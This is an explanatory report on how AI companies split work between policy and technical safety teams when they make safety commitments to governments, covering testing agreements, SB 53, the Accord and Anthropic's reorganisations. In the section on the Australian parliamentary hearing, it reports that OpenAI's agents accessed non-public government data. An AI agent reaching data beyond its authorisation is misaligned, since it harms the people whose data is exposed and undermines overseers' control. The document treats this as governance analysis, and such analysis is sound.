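# How AI companies coordinate policy and technical safety teams on commitments to governments

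## What companies promise governments, and why two teams are involved

Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, make safety commitments to governments. They promise to test models before release, let government evaluators examine them, report serious incidents and keep safeguards in place. These commitments may appear in a voluntary pledge, a testing agreement, a signed code, a contract, or a company policy that the law requires the company to follow. Officials rely on them because they seldom have another way to learn about a model before the public can use it.

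A policy team and a technical safety team usually share the work. The policy team meets officials, negotiates the wording of commitments and represents the company at hearings. The technical safety team tests models, builds safeguards and judges what the evidence shows about risk. Lawyers, security staff and product managers also take part. The boundaries between teams differ from company to company, but usually policy staff make the promises and technical staff have to carry them out.

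### What each team knows

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards work. To test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, for instance, evaluators choose a version of the model, connect it to suitable software tools and give it tasks such as finding a flaw in a program. They run each task many times and compare the success rate with a pass mark set beforehand. Each of these choices affects the result. If the evaluators choose a version with its safeguards switched on, it may refuse the task, and they learn something about the safeguards but little about the model's underlying ability.

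For that reason, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the US standards institute NIST. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department centre within NIST that tests frontier models. Its agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Pre-deployment evaluation therefore requires a good deal of engineering, because someone has to build a version with weaker or no safeguards, keep it from leaking and get it running on a system that the government's testers can use.

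Technical staff know how long testing takes and when each version of the model will be ready. They also know how far a reassuring test result can be trusted, because a model that fails a task in ten attempts may succeed on the hundredth, or with better tools.

Policy staff know who will read the results, what that reader has to decide, what the company has already told other governments, and what an ordinary-looking word means in a statute. They also keep track of who is in charge on the government side, which can be hard. By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official told The Information, a news site, that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according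 to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An evaluation team using a contact from last spring might well have sent its results to the wrong office.

Some promises take both technical and policy knowledge to interpret. Where the White House commitments of 2023 mentioned particular AI systems, they meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a definition that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, found in an accompanying document. Deciding whether a company's next model fits that description requires a technical comparison, which can be disputed because a model can lead in programming and trail in biology. The policy team judges whether officials would accept the company's answer.

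### From general intentions to duties and dates

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more followed in September. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In July 2025 the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In September 2025 California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord).

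The 2023 commitments contained little that anyone could check. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House fact sheet, includes a promise of "internal and external security testing" before release, but no deadline or pass mark. The companies also did not agree on a common set of tests, as the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that week. Officials called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

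At Seoul, each company agreed to publish a safety framework, which technical staff had to produce before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company policy that links levels of dangerous capability to tests, safeguards and decisions. Under the Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework was to include thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. Thresholds are the levels of capability or risk at which the company must respond in a stated way. The companies also agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. That commitment involves coordination between teams, but each company decides how to arrange it.

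SB 53 then gave the frameworks legal force. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records the legislature's finding that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The law requires them of large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so a company that departs from its own framework breaks the law. If a sentence that a research team drafted in 2024 as a statement of good practice was still in the framework in force in January 2026, it could become grounds for a lawsuit.

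The Accord departs from that approach. It is voluntary, and Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In June 2026 he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as an apparent shift from that scheme towards corporate self-policing. Yet officials and companies soon set deadlines for the Accord, the earliest being 31 December 2026, at a meeting described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

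So binding commitments are not necessarily more precise than voluntary ones. SB 53 is binding but leaves each company to write its own thresholds, while the Accord sets dates that a technical team can miss, though it carries no penalty. A company that sorts its commitments only by legal weight will prepare too little for those that are precise but not binding.

### What follows when a company breaks a commitment

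Commitments come in five kinds, and the consequences of breaking them differ a great deal.

| Kind | Dated example | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | The text in AGORA contains no penalty. The company risks its reputation and stricter rules later. |
| Testing agreement | CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 5 May 2026 | NIST announced no consequence. |
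| Signed code | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | The code itself carries no fine. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
| Statutory duty | SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can bring that action. |
| Government contract | US Defense Department awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, June and July 2025 | The terms decide. Usual remedies are termination, withheld payment or a claim for damages. |

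Testing agreements are the hardest of the five to judge from outside. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the full text was not public and that the press release did not specify enforcement or define which findings would call for action. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A technical team that built its procedures around the 2024 terms would have had to check those procedures again.

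A company that signs the EU code and then departs from it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the AI Act, though the departure is not in itself an offence. The company must then show compliance by other means, and it can be fined under the Act if it fails to do so.

California's $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough for the duty to apply, although violations can add up. The lawsuit itself would probably hurt more, since the state would have to say publicly which promise the company had broken. The penalty also applies to certain false or misleading statements, so a careless sentence from a policy team can itself be a violation.

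Contracts can override the other kinds of commitment. Under a closing provision of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a developer's federal contract prevails over the statute on any point where the two strictly conflict. Staff who negotiate a federal sale may therefore change the company's obligations to California, perhaps without having read its safety framework. It would be prudent for someone who knows the framework to read such contracts before they are signed.

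Unenforceable promises still matter. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and called voluntary commitments the operative mechanism for the most capable existing systems. That is one analyst's judgement, and it understates the role of SB 53, which has bound the largest developers since January 2026. It fits better for matters the law does not cover, such as giving government testers access before release. SB 53 does not require companies to provide that access, which in the United States still depends on their agreement.

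### How a promise goes wrong

Suppose a government institute wants test results on a new model by 1 June, because a minister will speak about AI that week. The company's policy lead agrees because the request is reasonable, the relationship matters, and the model is due for release soon afterwards.

The evaluation team will receive the final version of the model on 11 May, which leaves three weeks for testing. It plans to spend two weeks on cyberattacks, two on biological weapons and one on whether users can get round the safeguards. The same people and machines do all three, so the work takes five weeks. To finish in time, the team can drop the biological tests, start early on an unfinished version of the model, or cut the number of attempts at each task. Each option keeps the promise as written but changes what the government receives. If the team drops the biological tests and nobody explains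 this, the minister will describe the model as tested, and listeners will assume that the tests included biology.

The problem arose because the company fixed the date before anyone asked what could be done by then. The policy lead did not intend to mislead anyone, and the evaluators did competent work in the time they had. Companies have known about this difficulty for some time. Haven quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told Politico in April 2024 that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". She adds that companies have to fit the handover of models into their product schedules, for which they need the government's estimate of how long its tests will take.

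The opposite failure begins among the technical staff. Suppose that a week after the institute finishes its tests, a company researcher finds a way around the model's safeguards. The team retrains the model, confirms that the trick no longer works and releases the new version on schedule. This is sound engineering, but the institute's results now describe a version that the company didn't release, and officials may be relying on them. No one decided to withhold the change from the government, but no one responsible for considering what the government needed to know was consulted.

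If engineers don't tell the policy team about a safety problem, the company can miss a legal deadline and be fined. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most flaws that researchers find will fall well short of the law's definition of such an incident. When one does meet it, an engineer will probably be the person who discovers it, and an entry in a technical log could plausibly start the 15 days before any lawyer or policy officer hears about it.

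### What outsiders can learn about coordination

Most companies do not publish how their policy and technical staff settle such questions. The available evidence comes from a few sources, each incomplete in a different way.

Company policies set out who should decide. SB 53 has made them more useful by requiring each large developer to describe in its framework the internal governance practices that put it into effect. But the policies are still statements of intention, and a company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

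Announcements give dates and parties but little else. In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations but did not list them. CNA's account of the December meeting on the Accord names the companies that attended but not the people, so it is unclear whether anyone who runs evaluations was present when the dates were set.

Testimony before a legislature puts a named person on record, usually a senior executive with prepared answers. Court filings can reveal internal messages, but the claims in a complaint are one side's allegations until a court has ruled on them, and each side picks the messages that help its case. Freedom-of-information requests produce letters and emails between officials and companies. They rarely produce the company's earlier internal discussions, such as a policy officer asking an engineer whether a date was realistic, because these laws generally cover public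 bodies and not private firms.

Some of the official record is closed as well. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' reports from California's public records law, though the public will get anonymised annual summaries from 2027. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Successful coordination also leaves little public evidence, because nobody sues or leaks over a deadline that the company met. The known cases therefore overrepresent failures, and nobody can use them to estimate how often the teams succeed.

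Four major developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By June, according to Haven, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, while OpenAI's position on pre-release access was uncertain. The delay is reasonably well documented, but its cause is not. Policy staff may have promised too early, engineers may have had no secure way to share an unreleased model, or the two sides may have disagreed about terms.

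## Dividing decisions between the policy team and the technical team

In the invented case of the 1 June deadline, the policy lead could promise a date without the evaluators' agreement. She held the decision right, meaning the authority to settle a question inside the company, and at most had to consult or inform the evaluators. A reporting line connects an employee to the manager who sets her priorities, pay and prospects of promotion. Decision rights usually follow reporting lines, since managers tend to settle what their staff disagree about, but a company can separate them. For example, an evaluator can report to the head of policy and still make the final decision on a pass mark.

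Job titles are a poor guide to who works with governments, because "policy" has two meanings in AI companies. Public policy staff deal with governments, while usage policy staff write the rules for customers, such as a ban on asking a model for help with nerve agents. An engineer who works "with Policy" may therefore never deal with government officials.

A company can place its evaluators under the policy leadership, in a research or safety organisation, or in an office between the two. Anthropic has used all three arrangements, sometimes two at once, and is the main example below.

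### Evaluators under the head of policy

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for ways the company's models could cause serious harm. Logan Graham has led it since November 2022, according to the CV that Graham (2025) submitted as a witness to a US House committee. It is unclear where the team originally sat within the company. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* lists six teams that worked on safety and places this work outside them, under a member of technical staff who had been a UK government official.

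Goldman (2025) reported in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* that by September 2025 the red team had about 15 researchers and belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to technical leaders. Clark told Goldman that putting the red team in the policy division was a "very intentional decision", and that the team produced evidence for both the company's own choices and public debate.

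For at least part of 2025, Anthropic divided work on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), between its policy and scientific sides. That year it advertised for engineers to join the Frontier Red Team, on the policy side, and test whether models had crossed thresholds in autonomous replication, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical research (*Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, 2025). The results fed into decisions on release. Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the framework itself, was reporting to the chief science officer in February 2025, as Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2025).

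Access to officials is the clearest advantage of this arrangement. Graham had advised the British prime minister on technology before he joined Anthropic, and he wrote that he frequently briefed allied governments. The company also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether its models would reveal sensitive nuclear information, and then to build a tool that flags dangerous conversations. When evaluators and government specialists share a manager, a finding passes through fewer people before it reaches an official who can use it.

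Distance from the engineers need not slow the testing. According to Anthropic, red team staff had built systems that ran thousands of variants of a test and cut evaluation time from days to minutes. The distance also did not stop the company from acting on a worrying result. In February 2025 a controlled trial indicated that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five red team members left a conference session to study the results in a hotel room, and Anthropic held the release for ten days. The account of the trial and delay is second-hand, from a retelling of a TIME investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya.

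The weak point in having a red team report to the head of policy is the team's independence. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a team's place in the organisation chart shapes its incentives, and that at Anthropic "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". A head of policy may want reassuring results before a difficult meeting, or alarming ones if the company is asking for regulation that its rivals oppose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using safety fears to win rules that favour his company, and Amodei called Huang's comments "an outrageous lie". Nobody in that exchange produced evidence that the red team had distorted a result, but a team that works for the company's chief advocate will find it harder to rebut that suspicion.

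Anthropic told the red team to publicise its findings, which Goldman found unusual among AI companies. A later job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, listed turning technical findings into "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public among the duties. Because of this public role, a striking demonstration probably helps a researcher's career more than a careful result showing that nothing has changed. The role doesn't seem to lower pay, as the advertised range was $320,000 to $850,000 a year.

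Facebook's history shows the risk of letting staff who depend on a government's goodwill help decide technical or disciplinary questions. Its public policy staff had a say in whether the company enforced its content rules against politicians. In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's public policy head in India, had opposed applying the hate-speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a politician from the governing party, and had told staff that punishing the party's politicians would damage the company's business there. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, criticised the company for making one organisation responsible both for the platform's rules and for keeping governments happy. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, confirmed that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, but said her opposition was not the only factor in the decision to leave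 Singh on the platform. Facebook banned Singh in September 2020.

The parallel is imperfect because Facebook's staff were judging individual politicians, some of whom could retaliate, whereas an evaluation yields a number that another team can check by repeating the test. A policy chief can do little to change that number, but she has more influence over which tests the technical team runs and which results it publishes, so those decisions should be protected from her influence.

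### Evaluators in a research or safety organisation

OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their red teams closer to technical security and research, according to Goldman. OpenAI's tests feed into its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it placed the post in its Safety Systems organisation, while a separate global affairs department dealt with governments. Google DeepMind's parent company also has a global affairs department. These facts show where the teams are placed, but not who prevails when a government asks for a test the evaluators think useless or a date they think impossible. Goldman's comparison is also a year old and covers only red teams.

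Safeguards, the part of Anthropic that detects and prevents misuse of its models, has specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised for an engineer to build evaluations that run while a model is in training, after each update and before launch. The advertisement, *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* (2026), covers misuse, users' well-being and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

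Evaluators who work this way can notice a problem weeks before the final version exists, while there is still time to retrain the model. They also know when a version has changed, which would have helped in the earlier example of the researcher who fixed a safeguard after a government institute had finished testing. But news reaches officials more slowly, because a government affairs colleague usually has to understand the finding before passing it on. Anthropic has tried to provide for this handover. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, lists working with government affairs staff and representing the team's work in policy documents among the manager's duties.

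This arrangement protects findings from diplomatic pressure but exposes them more to commercial pressure. If one executive is responsible for both the launch date and the evaluators, a finding that delays the launch is a problem for the person who sets the evaluators' pay. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He said his criticism was not about one particular company, so it is not evidence against this reporting line in particular. His move does show that good evaluators can take their skills to an outside assessor, so managers who ignore them risk losing them.

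Promotion within a technical organisation depends largely on technical work. An evaluator advances by building better tests and sturdier tools, and may get little credit for explaining a confidence interval to a ministry. Unless her manager counts that work, she will reasonably avoid doing it again.

### An office between the two

Anthropic changed its arrangement on 11 March 2026, according to *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (Ekpotu, 2026). It combined the Frontier Red Team, the Societal Impacts team (which studies how people use AI) and the Economic Research team into the Anthropic Institute. Clark became Head of Public Benefit and took charge of the institute. Anthropic announced that Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, had become Head of Public Policy.

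Clark, who had led the policy division, still leads the red team but no longer runs the staff who negotiate with governments. This removed one conflict of interest, because the executive above the evaluators no longer answers for the company's success in a particular legislature. Anthropic did not say who Clark or Heck now reports to. If they report to the same person, that person may still have to weigh a damaging finding against a delicate negotiation.

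Two Anthropic advertisements for red team posts do not fit the new structure well. The one for autonomy research and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* both describe the team's plans for 2026 but place it "within Anthropic's Policy organization". Anthropic most likely wrote them before March and did not update the wording. They are weak evidence that the team still reports to Heck, and the March announcement outweighs them.

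Clark told Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, that he had been considering such a role since November. He attributed the move largely to the pace of AI progress. He found that in 2025 he had spent more time on policy matters, such as California's SB 53, than on AI research and other subjects he wanted to follow. The public policy team tripled that year. His account suggests that the reason for splitting the job is practical as well as principled, because one executive may not have time to run both a growing lobbying operation and a research group.

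The institute still has access to governments. Clark sits on a commission of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, under his new title, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. The red team's researchers translate technical findings into evidence for "decision-makers in national security, policy, and industry", according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. Officials may hear from Heck's staff about what the company wants and from Clark's about what its models can do. That separation could make the evidence more credible, but it could also leave a ministry with two accounts that don't match, unless somebody compares them first.

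The effect on speed is harder to judge. A separate office adds two handovers, because its evaluators must get models from the engineers and pass results to the policy team. They also need computing power. Apart from the main training runs, Anthropic allocates computing power week by week according to "what seems most important", and Clark told Field that he expected no conflict. But an office without a reserved share must compete for computing power every week, including the weeks before a launch, when product teams need the same machines.

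Field also asked what would happen if the institute's findings made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the co-founders shared similar values about disclosure and that he and Amodei had recently agreed on its importance. His answer relies on the views of particular people. Herb Lin of Stanford University had told Goldman six months earlier that whether a company puts security concerns before its business depends on who leads it when it has to choose, and that the leaders may have changed by then. Clark also described safety research as a "profit center", because customers buy from companies they trust. That gives Anthropic a reason to fund the institute, but less reason to publish a finding that would frighten those customers.

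Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a stricter standard for outsiders. An external reviewer of the company's risk reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may anyone above the reviewer in the reporting chain. Employees who hold shares cannot meet that standard, whichever team they are on. A middle office can make evaluators independent of the policy team's goals or the product team's deadlines, but not of the company's interests.

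The institute offers its staff a career in published research. It began with about 30 people, and Clark expected the number to double every year, which would create senior posts quickly. Its researchers risk becoming known for studies of AI and society while other teams run the tests that releases depend on.

Microsoft's middle office is its Office of Responsible AI. The company says this office sets internal rules for building AI systems and works with outsiders on new laws and standards. A separate AI Red Team does hands-on testing. Anthropic, by contrast, has put testers in its middle office and moved most government work elsewhere. Microsoft's arrangement should help its negotiators know what the internal rules require, but it does less to ensure that they know how long a test will take.

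### Which Anthropic team runs which tests

A government that wants to discuss a biological test with Anthropic can't assume that the red team is responsible for it. In 2025 the red team advertised for engineers to evaluate biological and chemical capabilities. By 2026 the company was recruiting a Safeguards manager to "own the quality" of capability evaluations in biology and to turn the results into deployment recommendations, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Research* page of November 2025 listed biosecurity as part of the red team's work, but the company's current description of the team covers cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

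This looks like a transfer of biological testing from the red team to Safeguards, but Anthropic has not announced one. National security can include biological weapons, and two teams can test the same subject for different purposes. The change may also have begun before the March reorganisation.

Safeguards and the red team have overlapped on cyber testing for longer. In 2025, Anthropic advertised a "dual hatted technical and policy role" on Safeguards whose main task was to create and run cyber evaluations. The red team was also doing cyber evaluations at the time, and its 2026 advertisement sought researchers to measure what models can do in realistic attacks and to build demonstrations for policy stakeholders. The evidence more consistently suggests that the red team handles work on autonomous systems. Safeguards handles everyday misuse, prompt injection and users' well-being.

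None of these documents shows which team makes the final decision when their results differ, or whether the red team still runs every autonomy and cyberattack evaluation the safety framework requires. A job advertisement describes the work a manager hopes to assign, which may change before anyone is hired. A government would be prudent to ask which person is responsible for each test.

### Who speaks to governments

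In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after OpenAI's agents accessed non-public government data. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who travelled from the United States. Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, its international special envoy, who both appeared by video. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported their answers.

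Kwon told the committee why OpenAI had delayed telling the people affected and conceded that its response "was not good enough". He said that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power now went to improving alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. Orr said Anthropic had looked for cases of its models interacting with Australian government systems without authority and had found none. Bleich spoke more generally about why safeguards had to advance along with the technology.

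OpenAI had a failure to answer for, which calls for someone senior enough to apologise and change the practice, while Anthropic had no known Australian incident. Their choice of witnesses therefore doesn't show that they have different theories of organisation. The answers do show why a company might want both kinds of witness. A strategy chief who reports that the search is complete is repeating what engineers have told him, whereas a technical leader can describe how they searched but may make promises he has no authority to keep.

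Orr, a technical manager, told parliament that Anthropic would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected misaligned activity by its AI. He may well have cleared those words beforehand. If he hadn't, lawyers, security staff and government affairs staff would have to meet a deadline they hadn't agreed to. Technical teams can promise too much, just as policy teams can, so the rule about agreeing dates in advance should apply to whoever is speaking.

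### A proposed division of decisions

The table below is the author's proposal and does not describe any company's practice. It works with any of the three reporting lines, because it assigns decisions to roles. The safety framework lead is the executive responsible for the company's safety framework. At Anthropic this would be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework. Formal approval by a chief executive, a committee or a board is in addition to these working decisions.

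**Author's proposal: who decides what in a commitment to a government**

| Question | Who decides | Who must agree | Who is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test design | Head of evaluations | Head of security, if the test needs a model with weaker safeguards | Policy lead, lawyer |
| Thresholds | Safety framework lead | Head of evaluations, lawyer | Policy lead, product manager |
| Access terms | Policy lead | Head of evaluations, head of security, lawyer | Safety framework lead, product manager |
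| Timing | Policy lead | Head of evaluations, product manager | Head of security, lawyer |
| Wording | Policy lead | Head of evaluations for technical claims, lawyer for legal effect | Safety framework lead, staff who deal with other governments |
| Release of results | Head of evaluations | Head of security and lawyer, but only on withholding secret or dangerous details | Policy lead, before release |

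The policy lead has no veto over test design or results. She can object, and evaluators should listen, since she may know that a minister needs an answer to a different question. But if she could block a result, every reassuring finding would be open to the criticism that Stamos made of Facebook. Evaluators don't run the negotiation. They can refuse a date that doesn't allow enough time or a sentence that the evidence doesn't support, and the policy lead chooses among the remaining options.

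Access terms need the most signatures because they can go wrong in many ways. Anthropic has given US and British government testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with details of how the safeguards work and a list of known weaknesses. This material helps testers learn more, but it would also help anyone who stole it. The head of evaluations should therefore confirm that the access is sufficient, and the head of security should confirm that the company can protect the material.

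When two people who must agree cannot, either should be able to refer the question to a named executive who manages neither of them. Both put their positions in writing, and the executive answers within two working days, because delay usually favours whoever wants to leave things as they are. An evaluator who thinks someone has bypassed the decision process needs another way to complain. Under Anthropic's framework, staff can report breaches of the framework itself anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

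Disputes over access occur. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The following case is invented and does not describe the Anthropic dispute.

The UK's AI Security Institute asks a company for a copy of its new model without safeguards, to install on the institute's own computers. The institute wants to test the model on 50 hacking tasks, 400 times each. The policy lead is inclined to accept, because a summit is approaching and a rival has already agreed. The head of security refuses to let the model leave the company's machines. The policy lead then suggests the public version, with its safeguards on. The head of evaluations rejects that, because the model would refuse most of the tasks.

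The policy lead decides the access terms, but she needs the head of security and the head of evaluations to agree, so she asks each what they would accept. The head of security proposes an isolated server inside the company, which the institute's staff can use remotely. The head of evaluations checks that every task will run there, the lawyer approves the terms, and the institute accepts.

The work would also take a day too long. The server takes five days to set up and can handle 1,250 attempts a day, so the institute's 20,000 attempts would take 16 days, or 21 with setup. The company plans to release the model 20 days after finishing it. The policy lead can't promise results before release unless the head of evaluations agrees that the work fits. For it to fit, either the product manager has to delay the release by a day or the institute has to make fewer attempts.

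The number of attempts is part of the test design, so the head of evaluations discusses it with the institute. Cutting it from 400 to 375 per task would bring the testing down to 15 days, which fits the schedule. She calculates that if the model succeeds at a task once in every hundred attempts on average, the chance of seeing at least one success falls from 98.2% with 400 independent attempts to 97.7% with 375. She and the institute accept the difference. If the policy lead had been free to set the number and had offered ten attempts per task to please the product manager, the chance would have been 9.6%, and the institute could easily have missed the ability.

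While the institute is working, the company's evaluators run the same tasks and find that the model solves four that no earlier model had solved. The policy lead asks them to keep this from the institute until after the summit, but she can't require it under the division of decisions in the table. The head of security and the lawyer check the results only for details that would help an attacker, and the head of evaluations sends them to the institute that afternoon. The policy lead has known about the results since the morning, so she has a few hours to warn the officials preparing the minister's speech.

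## Drafting a promise that can be tested and kept

The person who signs a commitment is rarely the one who later has to show that the company kept it. By then the negotiators may have changed jobs, leaving their colleagues with only the text to work from. A good draft is clear enough for an engineer to work out what to do and for an official to work out how to check it. The Accord is a useful text to practise on because it is short and its signatories have had to turn general statements into work with deadlines.

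### What six companies signed

President Trump and six company leaders signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company signatories were chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The Accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

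The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
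2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also committed to meeting regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that turning the four layers into law might later make sense.

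The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and creates no government certificate, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who each test something different, and all six could truthfully report that they had complied.

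A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, doubted that the companies had promised anything. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the negotiator wrote that CFIUS agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord's main sentence, the signatories "believe each company should" put the four layers in place. Nobody can show that such a sentence is false, and a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should". The negotiator found "will" only in the passage about regular meetings.

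That criticism is fair, but it leaves out the Accord's closing sentence, in which the companies state that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A company that wanted to escape the commitment could still quote the first sentence to critics who quoted the last. Careful drafters would have noticed that the two sentences conflict and chosen one of them.

### The milestones of 3 December

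Officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set dates. Reuters reported the White House's statement in a story carried by CNA and in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Milestone | Undertaking | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed | 31 December 2026 |
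| Announce how and when the company will introduce technical controls on its models | Agreed | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | Committed | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim" | 31 January 2027 |

The verbs in the commitment distinguish promises from targets. A company without an auditor on 1 January has broken a promise. If its board committee has not met by 1 February, it has missed a target but can still say that it tried. Staff who copy these dates into a project plan should copy the verbs too, or the company may mistakenly tell other governments that it promised a board review by January.

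The second milestone is also easy to overstate. Reuters described it as announcing a process, while Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the passage as "a roadmap and timeline". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its other quotations from the statement match Reuters's. Under the wording Sputnik quotes, a company can meet the December date by announcing when it will have the controls, even if none works yet.

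The auditor's job changed between September and December. Under the Accord, an outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, which could take a few weeks each year. Someone hired "to monitor model safety" might need continuous access to the models. A company had 28 days to find an auditor and sign a contract, so its policy lead needed to ask officials immediately which job they meant.

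### How companies fared on the 2023 commitments

Nobody defined in advance what would count as keeping the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

Because the eight commitments did not define what counted as meeting them, the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it, became three indicators covering secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats and limits on staff access. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024.

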